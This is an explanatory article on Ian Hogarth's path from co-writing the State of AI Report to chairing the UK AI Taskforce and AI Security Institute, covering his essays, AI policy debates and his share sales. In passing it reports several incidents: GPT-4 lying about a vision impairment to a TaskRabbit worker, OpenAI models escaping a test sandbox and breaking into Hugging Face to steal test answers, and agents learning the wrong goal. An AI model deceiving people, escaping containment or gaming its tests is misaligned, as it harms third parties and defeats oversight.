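# Ian Hogarth's Move from the State of AI Report to the UK AI Taskforce

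## The State of AI Report under two authors, 2018 to 2022

In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, became chair of the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce, a new body to research the safety of advanced AI. He stepped back from the State of AI Report, the annual survey of the field that he had written with another investor, Nathan Benaich, since 2018. The next edition, *State of AI Report* (2023), came out that October with only Benaich's name on its cover.

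A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The most capable ones are called frontier models. Hogarth had been writing about what governments would do with such technology since the report's first year.

### A free slide deck

The State of AI Report is a set of slides, free to download and reuse, that covers a year of AI research, business and politics. Benaich and Hogarth (2018) described the first one, *State of AI*, as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen". They thanked Mary Meeker, the American investor whose yearly slides on internet trends had made the format familiar in the technology industry. The report's structure barely changed for four years.

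| Edition | Published | Main sections | Credited producers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 29 June 2018 | Research, talent, industry, politics | Benaich, Hogarth |
| 2019 | 28 June 2019 | The same, plus China | Benaich, Hogarth |
| 2020 | 1 October 2020 | Research, talent, industry, politics | Benaich, Hogarth |
| 2021 | 12 October 2021 | Research, talent, industry, politics | Hogarth, Benaich |
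| 2022 | 11 October 2022 | Research, industry, politics, safety | Benaich, Hogarth and two research assistants |

The talent section covered who can build AI systems, where they work and what they earn. The first deck names no outside reviewers. In the 2021 *State of AI Report*, Hogarth and Benaich (2021) thanked fourteen, including the researcher Andrej Karpathy. In the 2022 edition, Hogarth and Benaich (2022) thanked six for "critical review", four of whom had also reviewed the 2021 edition. The decks list only the names, so readers cannot tell what the reviewers objected to or whether Hogarth and Benaich changed anything in response.

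Every edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months (eight in 2018, nine in 2022), and the following edition opens with a scorecard. Hogarth and Benaich grade their own predictions "yes", "no" or "sort of" and add a line of evidence, so readers can check the grades. Some grades are generous. In 2021 they predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the leading model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They graded this "yes" in 2022, citing a Google model that had about a fifth of the parameters and scored more than a percentage point below the best score.

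### The two authors

Benaich studied at Williams College in Massachusetts, took a PhD in cancer research at Cambridge and then went into venture capital. When the first report came out, he was still a venture partner at Point Nine Capital and was setting up his own firm, Air Street Capital, which invests in young AI companies. He had also founded RAAIS, a community and yearly summit for people who research or apply AI.

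Hogarth studied machine learning as part of his engineering degree at Cambridge. For his master's project, he built a computer vision system to classify images of breast cancer biopsies. In 2007 he co-founded Songkick, a concert service that had 17 million users a month, according to the first deck. He ran it until early 2016, according to a 2019 music-trade item carried by The Orchard. He then became an angel investor, putting his own money into very young companies. His biography in the decks lists investments in over 30 start-ups in 2018 and more than 100 in 2021, including AI companies. In 2021 he co-founded Plural, an early-stage investment firm for European start-ups. He was also a visiting professor at University College London, where he worked with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist known for her work on the state's role in innovation.

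It is hard to establish how Benaich and Hogarth split the writing, because the credits in the decks do not assign sections to either man. They spoke for the report together in Fortune magazine, in *What's big in A.I. this year* (Kahn, 2021), and on the podcast Orchestrate all the Things, in *The state of AI in 2022* (2022). Both signed the launch text of *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), but it refers to "my friend Ian Hogarth", so Benaich evidently drafted at least the opening. The only credit by subject is in that text, where Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge PhD student, is thanked for help "particularly on AI Safety". The other assistant, Othmane Sebbouh, was a PhD student in Paris who had also worked on the 2021 edition. Hogarth may have written the politics slides, which closely follow an essay of his, but that is an inference from their subject.

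### "AI Nationalism"

Hogarth's essay *AI Nationalism* predicted that fast progress in machine learning would create a new kind of geopolitics, in which states fund and protect their own AI companies and keep foreign buyers away from them. He published it on his own website on 13 June 2018, sixteen days before the first State of AI Report. He had been giving the essay as a talk for nine months, and he thanked Benaich, among others, for comments.

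Hogarth argued that machine learning could unsettle relations between countries in three ways. First, it would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and the country that invested best might end up the richest. Second, it would change warfare. Third, more general AI would speed up science. He thought this might be the deepest source of instability, because the country that led in AI might also be the first to build, say, a working fusion reactor. Governments could not ignore such high stakes, so they would spend far more on AI, and the resulting race would shorten the time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

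Hogarth listed nine things a government could do, roughly in order of how often governments had done them, from funding research to nationalising companies. He expected governments to do much more of the things near the end of the list, and his test case was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He conceded that Google had been an excellent owner, and that to stay independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars at a time when investors rarely gave such sums to companies without revenue. He still thought Britain would be better off with an independent DeepMind, and asked whether the government should buy it back.

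He distinguished what he forecast from what he wanted. In the long run, he wanted AI to be a global public good, run by a non-profit body that he pictured as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. In the meantime, he favoured a defensive "AI Patriotism" for smaller countries such as the UK, because he thought a stronger Britain would have a say when states settled global questions about AI.

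If national spending feeds a race that brings AGI sooner, a more ambitious British programme adds to the danger Hogarth described. He saw part of this problem and called for more research into reducing the risks. But his case that stronger middle-sized countries would lead to shared control rests mostly on hope.

The phrase "AI nationalism" caught on. Matt Clifford, whom Hogarth had thanked for feedback on the essay, called it a "must read" that week in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*. In 2019 the New Statesman cited the essay's prediction in an article on AI and rivalry between the great powers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, later used the term critically, chiefly for the "arms race" rhetoric that presents AI as a contest with a single winner. The institute's main example is a 2021 report by a US national security commission.

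In the first deck, the argument appears under the heading "AI Nationalism" on five slides in the politics section. These slides summarise the plans of China, France, South Korea, the European Commission and the UK, with sums and target dates. Benaich and Hogarth followed them with slides on the American committee that screens foreign takeovers and on China's semiconductor imports of $260 billion a year, a figure also in the essay. Much of the rest of the section is about automation, jobs and basic income. The slides report what governments were doing and do not include Hogarth's proposals from the essay, the purchase of DeepMind and the global non-profit.

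Three of that year's eight predictions came from the same line of thought: a government would block an American or Chinese takeover of a leading machine learning company, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become part of the US–China trade war, and a major research institution would stop publishing key work for geopolitical reasons. Hogarth and Benaich marked the first two as correct in 2022, four years later, although the original deadline was twelve months. For the blocked takeover, they cited the chip maker Nvidia's attempt to buy the British chip designer Arm, which another entry on the same slide describes as cancelled.

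Hogarth's broader forecast held up well. By 2022, much of the report's politics section covered American subsidies for chip factories and Washington's order to Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their latest AI chips to China. He had also predicted that the US would bring no antitrust action against Google or Amazon, because it would want them strong against China, but the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020.

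### How safety entered the report

The 2018 report contained little about safety, all of it about reliability. Benaich and Hogarth showed how changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a vision system misread it. In one example, such changes made a system stop detecting pedestrians at a crossing, which would matter if the system were steering a car.

By 2021, the report's politics section had five slides on the chance that very capable AI might escape human control. One presented a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her median estimate for when someone could train a "transformative" AI, one with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, was 2052. Another slide reported that 68% of 524 machine learning researchers surveyed wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 49% in a 2016 survey. Hogarth and Benaich also counted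 the people working on alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and found fewer than 100 at seven leading organisations.

The State of AI Report briefly describes its method for that count. Its team did the research itself, covered both company and university laboratories, and left out safety work on nearer-term issues. The same report's summary gives a different figure, "fewer than 50" at "the major AI labs". The two figures may be compatible if the smaller one leaves out universities, but the report does not explain the difference.

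The State of AI Report first gave safety its own section in 2022. The 2021 deck has no safety section, and in the 2022 deck "Section 4: Safety" runs from slide 94 to slide 106. Orchestrate all the Things also noted in a podcast description in October 2022 that safety was featuring for the first time. The launch text for the 2023 edition called the section new, although the 2023 deck has the same list of sections as the 2022 deck.

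The section opens with warnings from Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, three early thinkers about machine intelligence. The next slide praises the British government for "taking the lead" on catastrophic risks and quotes its 2021 national AI strategy. Hogarth joined the government's effort eight months after the report was published. He and Benaich defined AI safety as the study of "catastrophic risks which future AI could pose to humanity", which leaves out bias and most present-day harms.

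Several slides explain technical work. One describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Another describes an experiment on how alignment can fail. Researchers trained software agents on a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the end, which showed that they had learned the skills of the game but the wrong goal.

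The evidence for growing concern is weaker than the slide titles suggest. The authors cited a survey in which 69% of respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority, under a heading about researchers who "increasingly believe" that safety is serious. That figure was one point higher than the one they had printed a year before, and the large rise came between 2016 and 2021. The comparison of safety and capabilities funding depends on how the authors classified companies. They counted investment in Anthropic, an AI developer in which Hogarth held shares, as safety funding, and investment in rivals such as Cohere and Inflection as capabilities funding. Even with Anthropic included, they found that safety funding was less than DeepMind alone had spent on its operations in 2018.

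Hogarth and Benaich estimated in the deck that 300 researchers were working full-time on AI safety, which is the best-known number in the section. They did not limit the estimate to any kind of employer there, but in the launch text they placed the 300 "at large AI labs" and compared them with "under 100" the year before. Benaich's summary on the *State of AI Report* website still had the large-labs version in July 2026.

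The deck's wording is more believable. The slide with the figure is mostly about new non-profits and training courses, which fits a count of the whole field. A separate estimate, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, gives a total of around 400 people and puts several of the newer organisations at about ten researchers each. If 300 of those 400 had worked at large laboratories, all the university groups and non-profits combined would have had about 100. Unlike the 2021 slide, this one has no note on method, so nobody can check the 300. The earlier figure covered only alignment researchers at seven organisations, so the apparent tripling in a year doesn't measure growth.

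Two of the nine predictions for the following year were also about safety. One was that an elected politician in the UK, the US or the EU would back a proposal to regulate AGI laboratories like biosafety laboratories, the secure facilities that handle dangerous germs. The other was that investors and donors would put more than $100 million into alignment organisations, as people came to see "the risk we are facing by letting AI capabilities run ahead of safety".

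## The April 2023 essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI"

Hogarth and Benaich had predicted that a politician would back biosafety-style rules for AGI laboratories. Six months later, Hogarth called for something similar himself in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay published by the Financial Times on 13 April 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months before the essay appeared, and the more capable GPT-4 a month before.

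Hogarth opened the essay with a dinner in London that February, where he asked an AI researcher how far off AGI was. The researcher said it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth noted that others' estimates ranged from a decade to more than half a century. He asked whether the researcher should warn people, got no clear answer, and went home shocked and then angry.

### From AGI to "God-like AI"

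Hogarth first defined AGI in the usual way, adding only that it could produce new scientific knowledge. He then replaced the abbreviation with "God-like AI" because he thought three letters could not convey how much such a system would change. He used the new term to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. He said that nobody had built one.

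The two definitions differ widely. A system that matches people at every task is well short of one that nobody can control, and researchers disagree about how quickly the first would lead to the second. Hogarth acknowledged later in the essay that much of the debate was about whether AGI would be God-like or only human-level. By renaming AGI "God-like AI", he took one side of that debate before arguing for it. He supplied the missing step in the last paragraph, where he predicted, without giving evidence, that someone would remove people from the learning process and so create an AI that could improve itself without limit.

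### The case that AI was moving too fast

Most of Hogarth's evidence for the speed of AI development concerned computing power and funding. He wrote that the computing power used to train AI models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, which works out at about sixfold a year. He expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times as much as the largest of 2023. Funding had also grown, from the $23 million that DeepMind received in 2012 to $20 billion for at least eight organisations in 2023. Divided among eight organisations, the 2023 total averages $2.5 billion each, about a hundred times what DeepMind received.

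To show how the computing power had improved the models, he cited the bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10% and GPT-4 in the top 10%. He also described a safety test in which GPT-4 had to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a visual puzzle that keeps out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had set the task, so the episode is evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone, but little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted.

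Hogarth contrasted this growth with the small number of people working on alignment. He reused the 2021 State of AI Report's count of fewer than 100 researchers and gave alignment researchers' share of the staff at three companies: 2% at DeepMind, about 7% at OpenAI and 42% at Anthropic. The count was 18 months old, and he did not use the higher estimate in the 2022 edition. He added that most resources were going into making AI more capable. Headcounts alone can't establish that, since the companies' other employees include lawyers and managers.

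Hogarth thought the work on making AI safe was "mostly cosmetic". Developers could stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers some of the time, but determined users kept finding ways round the safeguards, and nobody understood what was happening inside the models. He compared this with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Physicists had calculated beforehand that the explosion would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers could not make a similar calculation about their next model.

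### A few companies and their investors

Hogarth was angry that a handful of private companies were making decisions that might affect every life on Earth without democratic oversight. He described a race between DeepMind and OpenAI, whose leaders had themselves spoken of disaster. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011. Hogarth knew many of these people. He thought they sincerely expected AI to benefit humanity, had persuaded themselves that it would be safest in their own hands, and wanted a place in history. He wrote that many admitted privately that they had no way to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome government intervention. He did not name those who had admitted this, so readers have only his word for it.

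He included himself in the criticism. Since 2014 he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, and he held shares in Anthropic and in Helsing, a European defence AI company. He had found it hard to interest other investors in alignment, because venture capital rewards new capabilities. He wrote that he would now invest only in alignment, safety and narrowly useful AI. He described Anthropic as "locked in the same race" but did not promise to sell his shares in it. The sale of his stakes came up only after his appointment to the Taskforce that June.

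### The proposals

Hogarth wanted governments to hold hearings at which the heads of AI laboratories would testify under oath and be cross-examined by independent experts. He wanted legislators to ask for their timelines for building God-like AI, a complete record of the security issues found in testing current models, and evidence that they understood their systems and could align them. The hearings would have put private knowledge on the public record and made anyone who lied liable to a penalty, but they would not have slowed AI development by themselves. He did not say which country should hold them or what should follow if the answers were bad.

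Hogarth suggested regulating work on God-like AI the way governments regulate gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and narrowly useful AI the way they regulate new medicines. Governments control the virus research much more strictly and have at times halted it. He also described a thought experiment called the Island, in which everyone who wanted to build God-like AI would have to do it in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Attempts elsewhere would be illegal, and no system could leave for commercial use until it was "provably safe". He thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips.

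Hogarth's proposal depends on a line between God-like and narrow AI, which he did not draw. GPT-4 fits neither category, because it could do many things but was not God-like. He also did not say who would judge a proof of safety. Since he regarded alignment as unsolved, requiring such a proof amounted to an indefinite ban.

The shared research body was to resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments run jointly as a non-profit. In *AI Nationalism* Hogarth had pictured a global non-profit as a distant goal. Now he wanted "a practical plan" to turn the existing companies into such an organisation, so that nobody would gain by finishing first. He did not say which countries would belong, who would pay or what the shareholders would receive. CERN is an awkward precedent because its member states founded it from scratch, with no private owners to buy out. It also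 publishes its results, whereas the Island would have to guard its own.

Hogarth asked the companies to coordinate more closely or even merge, and he urged their staff to put his questions to their leaders. He didn't discuss competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. He had also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He expected the race to continue until a catastrophe, probably a major case of misuse, alerted governments and the public to the danger.

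### Reception and objections

Longreads, a site that recommends magazine journalism, called the essay "insightful — but also terrifying". Soon afterwards, the Financial Times columnist John Thornhill discussed the hearings and the CERN plan in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*. He called the international agency "a smart idea" but found it hard to imagine how anyone could create it quickly.

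Other readers rejected the premise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the blogger kai1527427 took the phrase "God-like AI" as a sign that Hogarth wanted an emotional debate, and pointed out that experts disagreed about whether AGI was possible. Without naming Hogarth, Orlowski (2023) described god-like AI in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* as a fiction that had taken over Westminster, and doubted that the field had made much progress. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) called the talk of hypothetical existential risks "a misguided bet with our future". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil later reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support.

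Hogarth argued that nobody could show the next models were safe, and that the stakes were too high to continue without knowing. He acknowledged that delay had drawbacks. His sister had died of a brain tumour in 2015 while the family hoped for a new treatment, and he understood why people wanted a superhuman intelligence to find cures.

Doubts about AI progress have held up poorly. By July 2026, staff at the leading laboratories were writing that their companies could be close to automating AI research. Extinction is still a forecast, and there the reviewers' complaint applies to the essay. Hogarth gave no probability. His one detailed scenario, borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has an AI remove acid from the oceans with a catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. kai1527427 replied that whoever connected such a machine would be responsible for the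 result, and warned that talk of God-like machines would help people escape blame. That is a fair worry about ordinary accidents, but it is less helpful in Russell's scenario, where nobody would survive to hold anyone responsible.

A second group of critics cared more about harm that AI was already doing. Hogarth reported that the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, believed companies used "hype" about dangerous AI to attract attention and capital. The institute wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Hogarth replied that present and future harms overlap and that governments should tackle both at once, which the billions flowing into AI ought to make possible. He also quoted Gebru's advice not to "attempt to build a God", which he thought many alignment researchers would accept.

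Thornhill likewise told policymakers to take both concerns seriously. But legislators have limited time, attention and money, and nearly all of Hogarth's specific demands concerned God-like AI. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) made the same complaint more mildly. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to AGI as the sole focus and to the outsized resources that go to movements preoccupied with the far future.

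The practical difficulty in slowing down was getting countries to coordinate. In The Sunday Times' *Time is running out* (2023), the Oxford professors John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt warned that a state which slowed its AI development on ethical grounds could hand "a devastating advantage" to less scrupulous rivals. They still wanted countries to try for something like nuclear arms control, starting with the democracies. Hogarth thought the worry about China was exaggerated. He thought the Communist Party was unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and American sanctions kept the best chips out of China. His point about the Party is a guess about one government's motives, and while the sanctions were a reason to think the West had some time in 2023, they were no basis for a lasting agreement.

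kai1527427, who had listed Hogarth's investments, told readers to expect the advocates of regulation "to be among the winners". In the essay, Hogarth disclosed his Anthropic shares and asked for a plan that would turn the company into a public body, which could well have cost him money. Weaker rules might have made him money, since an established company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a new one.

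### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The requirement for scientific agreement on safety resembles Hogarth's rule for the Island.

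The next appeal came from employees of frontier AI companies, who published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total passed 1,200 within a day and that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), praised this restraint because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. He also reprinted a critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the wording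 played down the danger.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hogarth had expected it to take a catastrophe to prompt this kind of response, but the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

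In early September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the laboratories to coordinate, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing part in building its own successors, the step that Hogarth had left to his last paragraph. Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

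| | Hogarth, April 2023 | Employees, July 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down now? | Yes | No, but build the means | Yes, without halting training |
| Outside scrutiny | Hearings under oath | Not specified | Independent evaluators inside each company |
| Who builds frontier AI | A body like CERN | No change proposed | The existing companies |
| International part | Intergovernmental body, members unnamed | International effort with US support | Democracies, then authoritarian states where possible |

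Amodei's evaluators would have employee-like access and could watch a model during training, so they would learn more than a committee could in an afternoon. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. His plan is more detailed than Hogarth's and easier to start, but it leaves the companies in private hands. Amodei presented it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage, whereas Hogarth had blamed the race on money and wanted to take the profit out of it.

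Amodei also wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. This is a good answer to the pause letter and to Hogarth's hope that a pause would allow time to make AI safe. It is a weaker answer to his call for new institutions, which governments could have started to build regardless of what the models could do. The employees complained in July 2026 that the world still lacked the governance tools to set the pace.

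Amodei was also accused of self-interest. Berkowitz reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case to concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators access regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too.

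## Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce and its successors, and his AI investments

On 18 June 2023, nine weeks after the Financial Times published his essay, the British government announced that Hogarth would chair its Foundation Model Taskforce. The press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, listed his work on the State of AI Report first among his qualifications, ahead of founding Songkick and Plural. He would report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary, Chloe Smith.

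The government gave the Taskforce an initial £100 million and modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had unusual freedom to make decisions quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hogarth's team was to research the safety of foundation models and have results ready for the first global summit on AI safety later that year. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

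These powers were far weaker than the ones Hogarth had called for in his essay. The Taskforce could study a model if the developer cooperated, but it could not stop anyone from building one.

Hogarth's job was a direct ministerial appointment, meaning ministers chose him for a post that has no basis in an Act of Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2024) describes such posts as usually short-term and advisory, but Hogarth held his for at least two and a half years.

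### From Taskforce to institute

Three months into the job, Hogarth gave evidence to a House of Lords committee that was starting an inquiry into large language models. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he repeated the essay's figures on computing power and investment, and forecast that the computing power used for a model might grow by as much as a million times over the next decade. That is about fourfold a year, slower than in the decade before, but he still expected "pretty breathtaking capabilities". When asked whether the technology was overhyped or underhyped, he said it was underhyped.

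He also told the committee that GPT-3 had been the only model of its size when OpenAI trained it, and that he thought there were now more than a hundred. He expected about ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. Ben Brooks, the head of public policy at Stability AI, also gave evidence that afternoon and objected that the focus on an arms race for larger models overlooked other trends. Stability AI was one of the companies Hogarth held shares in when he became chair.

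In his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), published on 30 October, Hogarth wrote that the research team had tripled in capacity and had a combined 150 years of experience in frontier AI research. The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. It had also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for British researchers.

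At the Bletchley Park summit that November, Sunak announced that the Taskforce's work would continue in a new AI Safety Institute (AISI). Hogarth stayed on as chair. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, wrote to a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

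By 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had become one of the largest government bodies of its kind. It says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for testing. AISI still has no regulatory power, and AI companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models.

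AISI's director, not Hogarth, ran it from day to day. Oliver Ilott was director until 2025, followed by Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In 2025 the chair's post took ten days a year.

### The agreement on conflicts of interest

According to the notes to the June 2023 press release, Hogarth would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Tech Monitor reported that he had agreed to do this before he took over. The government had made a looser promise, that it was putting safeguards in place "with effect from the start of his role" and would check them regularly as the Taskforce's work changed.

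DSIT published the details sixteen months later, on 18 October 2024, in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register it updated in February 2025. Hogarth's agreement with DSIT's Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, had three main requirements and a separate arrangement for Plural.

The first requirement was that Hogarth hold no investments directly related to the body's work. DSIT named five companies.

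| Company | Within the body's scope? | What Hogarth did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Conjecture | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Lakera | Yes | Sold his shares |
| Stability AI | Yes | Arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares |
| Faculty | No | Sold his investment anyway |

DSIT set the sale price of Hogarth's shares as of June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of what they were worth when he sold them. The chair of AISI can influence the value of AI companies and learns things about them that other investors do not know. Fixing the price prevented him from profiting from either. He kept any gains from before June 2023.

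Conversely, if a company's value had fallen after June 2023, the rule would have spared the seller the loss, provided a buyer was willing to pay the old price. DSIT does not explain what would have happened in that case.

The second requirement was that Hogarth take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. The third was that he not share non-public information from his work as chair with his outside interests.

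Hogarth agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope, but could otherwise carry on at Plural as normal. He gave a similar undertaking about direct economic interests in such companies. This second undertaking does not apply where he is a minority passive investor in a collective fund, meaning he has money in the fund but does not choose its investments.

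DSIT does not say how large any stake was, what Hogarth received, who bought the shares or when, although the sales were complete by the February 2025 update. Who the buyers were matters because they gained from any rise in value between June 2023 and the sale. DSIT also does not explain how the Stability AI arrangement works, for example whether someone else will receive the proceeds.

Hogarth also declared other investments that DSIT judged to be outside AISI's scope. DSIT required no safeguards for them and did not name them. Since he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, most of his AI portfolio is probably in this group. The register does not name the defence company Helsing either. DSIT's judgement may well have been right, but outsiders can't check it without a list of the companies.

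### What a seller gave up

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, according to The New York Times. It went public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported that month in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is about 440 times its value at the beginning of 2023.

Since the size of Hogarth's stake is not public, take an invented investor who held $100,000 of Anthropic shares in June 2023, and assume that the company was still worth $4 billion then. The investor owned 0.0025% of it. The same percentage of $1.75 trillion would be $43.75 million, but nobody who held on would still own the same percentage, because Anthropic issued new shares whenever it raised money. If those new shares reduced the investor's percentage by 40%, which is also an assumption, the holding would be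 worth

$100,000 × (1,750 ÷ 4) × (1 − 0.4) = $26.25 million.

An investor who sold at the June 2023 price received $100,000 and gave up about $26.15 million before tax. The holding would have reached $35 million with 20% dilution and $17.5 million with 60%.

Very little of this loss comes from the price rule. Suppose the shares had risen to four times their June 2023 price by the time of the sale. The investor would have received $400,000 at the market price, so the rule cost them $300,000, which went to the buyer. The other $25.85 million comes from not owning Anthropic shares after the sale, and any rule that required a sale would have caused that loss.

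The share price has also changed since the first day. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the shares stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, which would make the hypothetical holding worth nearly a quarter more. Nobody could have known this in 2023, and an investor without a public job might also have sold early.

Hogarth discussed the sale with The New York Times in May 2026, when Anthropic looked likely to be worth $900 billion soon. Six months later the company was worth almost twice that. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he said. He called the choice "expensive" but thought it was right.

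### A working investor in the chair

The sale dealt with the most obvious conflict. Kahn (2026) noted in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute* that developers often print AISI's findings in the technical reports they release with new models. A chair who owned Anthropic shares would have had a reason to want good results for Anthropic. The press release that gave AISI its new name also announced a UK government partnership with Anthropic and included a statement from Hogarth as chair, which would have looked very bad if he had still owned part of the company.

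His work at Plural is harder to defend, because Plural kept investing in technology throughout. In November 2026 it raised €1 billion, its largest sum so far, for start-ups in energy, AI infrastructure, defence and health. *Plural raises €1bn for Europe's defence, energy and AI founders* (Dina, 2026) named Hogarth as one of the firm's six partners. About two-thirds of the money is for new early-stage investments, and the firm expects to make 25 to 35 of them. The rest will go to companies already in its portfolio, which includes Helsing.

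The confidentiality rule forbids Hogarth to share what he learns with his outside interests, but he could act on it without sharing it, because he helps choose Plural's investments. Suppose he learned from AISI's tests that the next models would be very good at some office task, and a start-up selling software for that task then asked Plural for money. He could turn it down without telling anyone why. The start-up would probably be outside AISI's scope, so he would not have to recuse himself. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it would be almost impossible to detect.

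AISI's scope has also changed since 2023. Hogarth is a director of Unitary, which makes AI that detects harmful content online, and he led Plural's investment in it, according to his speaker biography at the technology conference Slush. Unitary's software is closer to AISI's work now than to the Taskforce's original work on foundation models, since AISI's minister listed child sexual abuse among the crimes it should worry about. The regular checks that the government promised in 2023 were meant for changes like this, but DSIT has not published the results.

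One argument for the safeguards is that AISI does not license models or fine companies, so its chair has less power to help a friend or hurt a rival than a regulator would. Ministers also wanted an investor. The 2023 press release praised Hogarth's "strong commercial experience and connections across the AI sector", and most people with such connections have money in the sector. Requiring the chair to leave an investment firm would be reasonable for a full-time post but a lot to ask for ten days' work a year, and the government would probably have had to choose from people who knew less about AI companies.

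Hogarth's arrangement looks fairly strict beside a more recent case. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a lobbying job at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal. DSIT had treated Hogarth's own shares that way in 2023, when it required him to give up his interest in Anthropic. For Plural it relied on recusal, and the public could not see the terms until October 2024.

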